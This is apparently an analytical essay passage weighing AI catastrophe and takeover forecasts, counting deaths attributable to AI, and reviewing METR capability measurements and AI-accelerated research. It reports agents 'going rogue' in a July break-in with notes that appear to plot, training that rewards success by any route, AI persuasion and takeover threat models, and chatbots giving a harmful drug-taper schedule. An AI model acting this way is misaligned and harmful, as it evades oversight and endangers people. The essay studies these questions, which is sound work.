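Narayanan hasn't changed sides. He says he isn't losing sleep over recursive self-improvement, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and *AI 2027*. But Narayanan's new wording provides a little, because it makes his and Kapoor's disagreement with people like Christiano depend more on whether automated research takes off.

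### Missing abilities

LeCun doubts that today's methods can lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that language models learn mostly from text and lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still held that view of language models. If he is right, someone has to invent a different kind of system first. That could take two years or two decades, so his argument is a reason to doubt short forecasts but doesn't show that the wait will be long.

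Marcus and Karpathy put more weight on reliability. Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, says each extra "nine" of reliability takes about the same effort, so going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Those nines matter a great deal on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

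Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap. AlphaZero, a program that learned games by playing against itself, surpassed every human chess player after a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because crashes do serious damage and developers could expand each round of testing only by a limited amount. On this view, high test scores are a poor guide to whether a system can do useful work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that was very little evidence that it could practise law.

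If this argument is right, AI systems will keep beating tests for the next five years while still needing supervision on long, untidy jobs. *AI as Normal Technology* also predicts, more specifically, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It would be serious if the prediction about persuasion clearly failed, because Christiano thinks persuasion is one of the ways AI systems could gain power. Tests with small stakes would not settle the question. In one, the act against self-interest was giving up a £20 bonus to charity, but many people give to charity without being persuaded by an AI system.

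Forecasts of slow progress on tests have done badly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert, surveyed in late 2025, thought that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The jump is smaller than it sounds because, according to a comment below the post, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

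This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect test scores to rise faster than usefulness. But test scores can't support a theory that fits any score, so the evidence has to come from real work. Their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The essay bears directly on recursive self-improvement, but its evidence is early and comes from two case studies. The "yet" in its title is also a large concession, because it implies that agents may be able to do such research later.

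The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the burden of proof has moved. He has yet to hear why AI could not learn any particular thing a person does, given that companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train on the recordings. That is a fair challenge to anyone who says "never", but it does not show how long the recording and training would take for thousands of occupations, or how reliable the resulting systems would be.

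Unreliability also protects hospital patients better than it protects the targets of an attack, because a hospital will refuse a system that fails one time in twenty, while an attacker can often try again. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a failure may alert the defenders, but a swarm of hundreds of agents can fail many times and keep trying. The missing-abilities argument is therefore more convincing for an AI system that has to run a country than for one that only has to cause damage.

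### Laboratories, factories and people

Software cannot by itself grow a virus or repair a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker making a biological weapon needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. AI may make the necessary information easier to get without removing these other barriers. Each remaining step is also a chance to stop the attack. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can track access to dangerous materials.

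The same dependence makes it hard for an AI system to cause human extinction and keep running. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people supply. A system that killed those people before it had replacements would soon stop working. It would first need large numbers of robots that could run mines, factories and power plants without human help. Building that many robots takes time even if the designs are perfect.

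New knowledge also takes time. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI can't discover everything by thinking, because many questions require experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy, and societies will limit how much these can be sped up. This objection only partly applies to Christiano's comparison between mathematics and machine learning, since neither field needs experiments on people. It applies more strongly to medicine, biology and manufacturing.

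If the physical argument is right, any mass killing caused by AI in the next five years will still need people to do the physical work, whether a terrorist, a soldier or a technician following bad instructions. The argument would be much weaker if AI and robots in a laboratory could turn written instructions into a biological product that is difficult to make, with no skilled staff, or if a factory could keep itself supplied and repaired for months without people.

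But AI can cause digital harm without robots. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted hacking. In *AI #191*, Zvi called one day in October 2026 probably the worst in the history of cybersecurity, after a leak revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, a day before the fix was due. He does not report any deaths. An attack on a hospital can kill patients, but causing a million deaths would take much more than disabling websites.

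People may also carry out the physical steps for an AI system because they share its aim, want its money or don't know what they are helping with. In Larsen's example, a system tricks someone into building a virus. This reply is strongest for diseases, because one laboratory might be enough to make a pathogen that then spreads mostly from person to person, whereas building a robot army requires an industry.

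The physical barrier is also temporary, according to theahura, because investors worldwide are putting large sums into robotics and major advances keep coming. But investment doesn't guarantee working machines, and he gives no date for them. The physical argument is therefore a good reason to doubt extinction within five years, but a much weaker reason to doubt an AI-assisted epidemic.

### Small disasters before large ones

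Dangerous industries have mostly become safer after people got hurt. *AI as Normal Technology* lists American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and airlines, where companies competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. After automated trading apparently contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had deployed its cars more cautiously.

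Defences can also improve without new laws. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded with faster updates, safer browsers and rewards for people who reported flaws. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no person can match. Defenders got more out of these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders could see inside their own systems.

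If AI follows this pattern, the next five years should bring more incidents, growing gradually in size, with better rules and defences after each one. Repeated failures of the same kind, or a first deadly incident that is already enormous, would count against the argument.

The reaction to the July break-in partly fits the pattern. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, though Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort. The alliance grew out of a complaint that Hugging Face had been unable to defend itself with the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, because the US government had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities, and had to turn to Chinese models. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that such restrictions could disarm defenders.

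Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. Asianet Newsable's *AI safety* reports that Amodei called for slower development and that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. Yet on 25 September, Hof (2026) wrote in the headline of *More agents go rogue* that AI companies "aren't slowing down yet". The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Stopping to repair safeguards is consistent with this argument, but a company that does so can start again when it likes. By November, Zvi's *AI #195* described new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and another weekly rise in cyber incidents.

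One reason the response may not involve much slowing down is the need for defences against other AI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls this the best argument for training much smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. A race to build such defences could protect people, but it could also bring forward the systems that Christiano fears.

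How much repairs can be expected to help depends partly on what went wrong in July. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as if it were human. Asianet Newsable reports that Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog, told her followers that people had set the wrong boundaries and rewarded the wrong behaviour. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, warns that the reasoning an AI model writes down may not show how it reached its answer, so notes in which the agents appear to plot are weak evidence that they did.

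These corrections are useful but less reassuring than they seem. Ghosh gives nearly the same diagnosis as Christiano, that training rewards success by any route, but they disagree about how hard the fault will be to fix. Doubts about the agents' notes also don't change the fact that the break-in happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident" for failures that complicated, tightly connected systems produce in ordinary operation. If the term fits, more such accidents should follow.

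People can learn from an accident only if they hear about it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in Europe's duty to report incidents. It cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which became known only later. When regulators learn of an incident months afterwards, their response is delayed too.

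In the historical examples, people also had more time to respond than they may have with AI. For decades no one expected carmakers to answer for safety, and modern standards took more than a century to develop. Many people died during that time, but no single crash could have ended the process. The response argument works only if governments and companies can act between the first serious warning and the first mass-death event. Christiano thinks that interval could be a year or two.

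Narayanan and Kapoor expect a longer timeline, but they have little faith in the institutions that would have to respond. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedure. As an example of recent federal progress on cyber risks, they cite a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination.

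## The case that AI is already killing people

Christiano and his critics disagree about a catastrophe that has not happened. Other people think AI is already killing people, because software drives cars that hit pedestrians, picks targets in wars and talks to people shortly before they take their own lives. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) lists a June 2026 New Scientist article whose headline makes this claim about war. Lawyers for bereaved families make a similar claim about chatbots.

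To test these claims, we need to ask what the system decided by itself, what a person decided, and whether the deaths would have happened without the system. The count depends on the attribution rule. A strict rule counts a death only if the system chose the fatal action, nobody could have intervened, and the victim would otherwise have lived. A moderate rule requires only that the victim would otherwise have lived, however much of the blame falls on people. This is also the test for an AI-caused death event. A loose rule counts any death in which an AI system played some earlier part, even if the victim would have died anyway.

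### Cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal (2019) describes her death as the first in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

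The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the system to recognise and react to jaywalkers. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that the system's braking was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but according to Just Auto it was off whenever the computer drove.

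A human operator sat in the driver's seat and could have braked. Keith Laing of the Detroit News reports that the board unanimously found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road and the system because she was looking at her phone. The board also listed three shortcomings by Uber.

To judge whether Herzberg would have died without the software, we can imagine a person driving the same Volvo normally, with the factory braking on. This is a better comparison than imagining that Uber had never tested the car, because that would also count the tyres as a cause, since the car could not have been there without them. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, so an attentive driver would probably have had a good chance of stopping. Her death passes the middling rule on that comparison, but it fails the strict one because the operator could have intervened.

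In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automation. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been on during the 30 seconds before impact. These can include crashes in which someone else hit a stationary self-driving car, so the total is not a count of the software's mistakes. Espeland (2026), presenting the same crashes for NHTSA, makes no safety claims from them.

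Companies must also report crashes involving driver assistance, where the software steers and controls speed but a person has to keep watching. Techyes lists 392 such crashes in the first nine months of reports, five of them fatal. The number of fatal crashes could be higher, because three quarters of the reports did not state how severe the crash was. All five fatal crashes pass the loose rule. How many pass the middling rule depends on what each driver and system did in the last few seconds before the crash.

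None of these figures shows whether automation makes roads safer overall. A self-driving fleet could kill some people who would otherwise have lived and still save many more.

### Weapons that select targets

The claim that a robot weapon hunted people in Libya comes from the UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The letter describes fighting in March 2020, when forces of the UN-recognised government attacked Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. Al-Monitor (2021) quotes its statement that the troops were hunted down by unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. The "or" leaves open which did so. The panel adds that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but a person can still guide a weapon that has this ability.

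The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed* notes that the panel did not address whether anyone died. The manufacturer denies that the drone can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. So nobody has publicly established which decisions the software made, which an operator made, or whether anyone died. Libya is the most famous alleged case of an autonomous weapon killing someone, but it adds no confirmed deaths to the count.

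The evidence from Ukraine is better, though the earlier of two cases there rests mostly on one man's account. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told reporters in June 2026 about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. He said ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front, then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which they searched an area and attacked whatever their software recognised. Operators had no video and could not intervene. The software selected the individual victims within an area that people had chosen, under their order to destroy everything in it.

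Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the toll at two Russian soldiers, with the caveat "if true", while Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, reports several. There is no footage of the attack. The unit surveyed the area afterwards with piloted drones and inferred that the quadcopters had killed the men. HuffPost Greece reports that Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test himself. If his account is right, the deaths meet the strict rule, although a piloted drone might have found the same soldiers an hour later.

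In the other case, which left wreckage, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), relaying the New York Times, says that operators sent the drone to that station and that software chose the target on the final stretch. The drone's makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching them.

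Investigators could tell this much because the drone's small Nvidia computer was unencrypted. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the computer's object-recognition code was still readable. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

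Whether the deaths in Zaporizhzhia count as killings by AI depends on how the rule is worded. The software aimed the drone and nobody appears to have been able to call it back, so three deaths count under a strict rule based on who controlled the last moments. But people had already decided to bomb a petrol station, and if "the fatal action" means that decision, the strict count is zero. The software's effect on the death toll is also unclear, because a piloted drone might have hit the tanks and killed more people, or lost its radio link to jamming and killed none.

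In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts.

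According to the officers, a person approved each strike, so the strict count is zero. The middling count depends on whom the army would have bombed without the software. The software may have caused thousands of additional deaths if the army would otherwise have run out of targets, but few if analysts would have drawn up much the same list more slowly. No one has published a count of deaths from strikes on people the software had marked, and even a complete count would not show what the army would have done without the software.

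Any rule for weapons must also define what counts as AI. Zachary Kallenborn, who researches drone warfare, points out in Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* that a landmine is a simple autonomous weapon because it explodes when someone steps on it, without anyone's approval. Under a rule based only on whether a person was in control, the first killing by a machine would date to long before computers. One way to exclude landmines is to require software that classifies what it senses, as the Zaporizhzhia drone's software did when it searched for propane tanks.

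### Chatbots

By early November 2026, news reports and court filings had linked chatbots to about 40 deaths. Nearly all were suicides or killings of other people, in roughly equal numbers, and a few were medical deaths or accidents. Companies design chatbots to talk rather than to act, so a person took the last step in every case, and none of the cases meets the strict rule.

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents say the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI denies causing his death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that Raine's own "misuse" of the product contributed, and OpenAI says ChatGPT pointed him towards help more than 100 times. Kazinform's *California parents file lawsuit against OpenAI following son's death* quotes a blog post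 in which OpenAI conceded that its filters had missed some content they should have blocked.

It is very hard to know whether he would have lived without the chatbot. OpenAI says he had thought about suicide for years before using it. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, says he had no history of mental illness and that police identified his long philosophical conversations with ChatGPT as a contributing factor (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). This is the family's account of what the police found, and "contributing factor" is weaker than the middling rule requires.

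A list of suicides among chatbot users cannot show how many the chatbots caused. If 100 million people use a chatbot regularly and 9 in 100,000 of them die by suicide each year, about the world average, then 9,000 users would die this way each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of them would have talked to it about their troubles. The published cases would look much the same whether the chatbot raised the risk by 1%, causing 90 extra deaths a year, or lowered it by 1%, preventing 90.

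The evidence of causation is stronger for Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. She worried that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews and asked ChatGPT about reducing it. According to her parents' lawsuit, filed on 27 October 2026, ChatGPT produced a day-by-day schedule that took her off the drug in about 25 days. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that she died about two days after her last dose, and that the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

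Wan decided to take less of the drug, and she might have done so without a chatbot. But the New York Times found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. Someone with that many doubts might well have stopped if the chatbot had told her to call her doctor. Her neurologist said he would not have considered reducing the dose. Her death probably meets the middling rule, although no court has ruled on the claims and people with severe epilepsy sometimes die this way even while taking their medication.

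Most of the killings are weaker cases. The widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says in her lawsuit that ChatGPT failed to recognise the gunman as a threat, but that does not show that he needed the chatbot's help. OpenAI had banned the account of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months before the attack. Those eight deaths are a fifth of the total for chatbots, but they would count only under a very loose rule.

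The number of lawsuits is still growing. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three new ones on 16 October, including the Habib case. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting separate suits by eight American states. These are allegations, and a settlement would end a case without establishing what caused the death.

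### From five deaths to thousands

| Case | Strict | Middling | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | 0 | Probably 1 | 1 |
| US driver assistance, first nine months of reports | 0 | Unknown | At least 5 |
| Libya, 2020 | None established | None established | None established |
| Bakhmut test, 2024 | 2, if the maker is right | 2, if the maker is right | 2, if the maker is right |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | 0 or 3 | Probably 3 | 3 |
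| Gaza | 0 | Unknown | Possibly thousands |
| Chatbots, to November 2026 | 0 | Probably 1, perhaps many more | About 40 |

The strict rule gives between zero and five deaths, all in one war. The middle rule gives about seven that are at least probable, plus an unknown number from Gaza, driver assistance and the other chatbot cases. The loose rule gives about 50 without Gaza, and including Gaza could raise the total a hundredfold. The table is incomplete because it covers only nine months of driver-assistance reports and leaves out industrial robots and medical software.

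People who say AI has killed nobody and people who say it has killed thousands may therefore agree about every event in the table. The largest remaining factual question is what the Israeli army would have done without its software.

### What incident databases record

Two public databases try to track harm from AI, and both rely heavily on news reports. The AI Incident Database has an entry on Libya that reproduces a news story about the UN report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to write and classify the entries.

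*Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor, calls the 2024 Bakhmut test the first "confirmed" case of AI systems killing people in combat, although the confirmation came from the company that supplied the technology. The entry is dated June 2026, when the story broke, so a chart of deaths by entry date will show a rise in 2026 that should appear in 2024. The OECD says that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

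Publicity also affects how many cases people find. Suppose 200 people a year die in a certain way, and journalists learn of 5% of the cases in one year and 20% in the next. The database would show 10 deaths for the first year and 40 for the second, even though the true number hadn't changed. Something like this has probably happened with chatbots. The Raines filed what was believed to be the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, and since then grieving families have had a reason to look through chat logs, which few parents would have thought to do in 2023. One couple found their daughter's conversations five months after she died.

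Chatbot use has grown too, so some of the increase may be real. Finding out how much would take a study that compares chatbot use among people who died with use among similar people who did not, or a coroner's office that checks for chatbot use in every suicide.

Compulsory reporting reduces the dependence on journalists but has its own biases. Going by the other makers' totals, Tesla accounted for 273 of the first 392 reported driver-assistance crashes. NHTSA warns that the ability to record and transmit crash data varies widely between manufacturers, so a company whose cars send back more data will learn of more crashes and report more. The NTSB complains in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that inconsistent recording limits what NHTSA's database can reveal. In 2025 NHTSA revised its reporting order so that several companies no longer have to report the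 same crash unless they have different information about it. This could reduce the number of reports even if the number of crashes stays the same.

Secrecy, by contrast, probably makes the military count too low. The Bakhmut test took two years to become public, and the Zaporizhzhia strike took seven weeks. If the Russian manufacturer had encrypted the drone's computer, investigators would have had much less evidence that software chose the target. Armies that want to hide their use of autonomous weapons can keep the count low.

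### Many deaths without one large event

The record refutes the claim that AI has never killed anyone. Herzberg's death alone probably does so under the middling rule. The record also makes some forecasts worthless. A person who said in 2020 that "AI will kill people within ten years" was predicting something that had arguably already happened.

The record so far is much weaker evidence about mass deaths. Outside Gaza, the largest single event that passes the middling rule killed three people. The 50-death event that forecasters are asked about would be more than 16 times as large, and an event that killed a million people would be 20,000 times larger again. A high total from many small events doesn't show that a single event could be that large. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but no one expects a single crash to kill thousands. Most of the deaths linked to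 chatbots likewise came one or two at a time, and nothing about them suggests how one conversation could kill as many people as live in a city.

Past disasters of other kinds may be better evidence of how often very large events follow small ones. The deaths recorded so far also differ in kind from the takeover that Christiano fears. In the wars, people wanted to kill and the software helped them. The Uber system and the chatbots had no plan to gain power. Someone could attribute every death in the table to AI and still put the probability of a takeover close to zero.

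Gaza is the hardest case for this reply. If the officers' account is right and the army could not have found so many targets without Lavender, an AI system was already a necessary cause of mass deaths. A forecaster who counts the war as a single event, rather than as thousands of separate strikes, could say that the date for mass deaths has passed. But most forecasts that give early dates are about AI systems that escape human control, which Lavender did not do.

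If armies drop their limits on autonomous weapons, the number of deaths under the strict rule could rise from a handful to thousands within five years, even if AI systems become no more capable than they are now. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but according to Kokhanovskyy it is talking to manufacturers about relaxing the ban. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is a civilian product that costs several hundred dollars. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, but they leave armies out of their argument.

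## How fast AI capability is growing

Armies could kill many more people with the software they already have, but an AI takeover would need systems that can carry out long, difficult projects with little help. People disagree about whether such systems will exist by about 2031 or much later. Both sides often argue from the same measurements, and the best known come from METR, the organisation that assessed Anthropic.

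### What a time horizon measures

METR collects tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity and pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

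A two-hour horizon means that an agent has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, not to how long the agent can work alone, and the agent usually finishes much faster than the person would. The even chance is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

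The professionals start each task with little background on it, so someone who already knew the code could be much faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR warns that most jobs are messier and that agents do worse on messy work.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives slightly longer doubling times of four months from Daniel Kokotajlo and four and a half from Eli Lifland, who both work at the AI Futures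 Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The tests had too few long tasks to distinguish a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one. The lengths of the long tasks were also mostly guesses, because METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31.

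Outside checks suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

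Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through much of that easier range in 2024, which may have made the trend since then look faster than it was.

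### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 167/16), which is about 14 months at four months per doubling, or 24 at seven. Counting from May 2026, an AI system would have an even chance of completing a month-long software task by the middle of 2027 at the faster rate, or by the spring of 2028 at the slower one.

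The competing doubling times give dates only ten months apart, both well before 2031. If the starting value were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date would shift by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower.

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds four times out of five, matters more because it reflects higher reliability. It was only 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would take about 5.8 doublings, which is 23 months at the faster rate, or 40 months at the slower rate, in September 2029.

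The extrapolation could fail if growth slows. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) forecasts slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, which would slow progress unless automated research made up for it. The extrapolation could also be accurate for METR's tasks but misleading about real work.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate the length of real tasks AI can complete. Using figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their own research, he estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Benchmark-based estimates for current models are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. If that ratio stayed fixed, performance on real work would lag behind benchmarks by about five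 doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. From March to October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, and the October rates imply a 50% horizon of very roughly two hours on this work, far above 16 minutes. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

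This unevenness helps explain Naam's low numbers. If an agent fails at a fifth of all jobs for reasons unrelated to their length, its success rate will barely reach 80% even on short jobs. His figures are therefore good evidence that companies still need people to check the work, but weaker evidence that agents cannot do long tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs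 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system would need this sort of judgement, as well as skill at coding, to choose its own research direction or plan a takeover.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Extrapolating from past doublings also leaves out the possibility that AI systems will speed up their own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". The current dispute is about a weaker effect, in which AI speeds up research that people still direct.

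AI companies report heavy use of AI in their own work. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic said in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Those percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

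But eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, it said in the public version of a document that the speed-up was still below that threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called exceeding twofold plausible.

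METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress was about twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR guessed about 80% of the speed-up came from AI.

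The August statement did not last long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) reports that on 10 November, after reassessing its position, Anthropic told the US financial regulator to treat the threshold as reached. There was still no evidence of a system improving itself autonomously.

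METR's result warrants caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other companies go faster, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

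The speed-up may also have other causes. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that addresses only part of the spending explanation, since money also buys staff, data and smaller experiments. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted.

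Estimates of the pace of progress also depend on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that one can still argue, based on publicly released models alone, that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is much harder to defend if Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is much more than the doubling of overall progress, which suggests that they overestimate the help, that other parts of research have sped up much less, or both. For example, someone who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for an experiment.

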